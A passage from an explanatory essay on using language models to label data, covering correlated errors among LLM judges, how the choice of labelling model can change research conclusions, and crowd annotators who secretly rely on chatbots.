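Only 4% of the confident labels are wrong, but these 320 errors go uncorrected because no person reviews the messages. If all 320 messages are urgent but politely worded, with phrases such as "no rush", the labels miss almost a third of the company's 1,000 emergencies.

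A second model may not catch them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. They used five openly available models with two kinds of instructions each, which made ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors, *ρ*, was 0.21. For *n* judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

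so ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Among three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56, which makes three judges worth 1.4. The three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Each was right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time.

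Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate models will all be marked wrong wherever the reference label is wrong. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and the models otherwise made independent errors 5% of the time, the measured correlation would still be about 0.33. That is well below 0.56 but would account for a good part of it.

Using models from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers. Errors were far less correlated between strong and weak models, at 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the best three judges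 alone reached 93.3%.

Shared errors also limit what routing between models can achieve. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and several language models apply the same rubrics. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. Ibrahim and Zaki concluded that Jev and the language models err on different items, but they too found only small gains from combining them, under 2 points. Both results support this kind of routing more as a way to save money than as a way to improve labels.

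Any classifier the company trains on the model's labels can then learn the model's errors, and a test set labelled by the same model would hide them. The company should therefore have people label the test set without seeing the model's answers, and check a random sample of the model's confident labels. If they checked 200 of the 8,000 confident labels, they would find about eight errors, which may be enough to notice that most involve the phrase "no rush".

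### When the choice of model changes a conclusion

Researchers often use labels to measure an effect, such as whether patients on a new drug report more rashes. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated this example with 10,000 patient records, three annotators and a true effect of 1.0.

| Annotator | Accuracy | Pattern of errors | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.0% | Random | 0.62 |
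| Second | 93.6% | Misses rashes mostly in patients on the new drug | 0.37 |
| Third | 93.8% | Misses rashes mostly in the other patients | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. The other two were almost equally accurate but would lead to opposite conclusions about the drug's safety.

Yang and Wang found something similar with real data when they had eight models score children's essays from a trial of a reading programme. All eight sets of scores showed a benefit, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human scores. The model whose scores best matched the human ones didn't produce the estimate closest to 0.44. In a second study, of Russian state television, some models' labels reproduced the finding that officials get credit for good economic news, while other models' labels suggested that officials get blamed for bad news.

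Models can share many errors and still differ enough to change a result. Yang and Wang found that leading models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of questions on two difficult tests. By comparison, two models that were each right 70% of the time would differ on at least 42% of questions if their errors were independent.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labels from models lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. In most of these errors, the labels failed to show a real effect. Newer models may do better, but labelling accuracy explained only a small part of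 the risk of a wrong conclusion. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%.

A researcher who wanted a particular answer could make a non-existent effect look significant in 94.4% of cases, and reverse the direction of a real one in 68.3%, by choosing among the models and wordings. Careful wording gave little protection, since the choice of wording explained less than 1% of the variation in risk.

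Human labels mainly reduced false discoveries. With just 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false discoveries was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But researchers often miss real effects with so few labels, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and instructions before seeing any results and reporting every combination tried. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) adds the simple check of comparing how common the important label is in the model's output and in a human-labelled sample.

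### When paid annotators use chatbots

A company that pays people to label data may receive labels produced by a model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about tasks in which online workers write text. Of the 100 who had run such tasks, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a chatbot. The paper also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using them for open-ended questions.

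The survey can't show how common the practice is, because the researchers volunteered to take part and often judged by style or unusual speed. Some may have accused honest workers, and others probably missed chatbot text. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it. Warnings and blocked copying and pasting were common precautions, but neither reliably prevents chatbot use. (Nine of the 155 people whose answers the researchers analysed said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

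These figures are for written answers, so they don't show how many annotators ask a chatbot which button to click. That would be even harder to detect, because a click has no writing style. A chatbot will usually pass gold items, and annotators who use the same one will agree with each other. If all three annotators paste a message into the same chatbot, the company pays 30 cents for one chatbot's answer, which it could have bought directly for less than a cent.

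The company can look for this by running its gold items through popular chatbots and noting which items they get wrong. An annotator who makes those same mistakes much more often than colleagues may be using a chatbot, or may have honestly misread the guidelines, so the company should ask the annotator to explain a few labels before withholding any pay.
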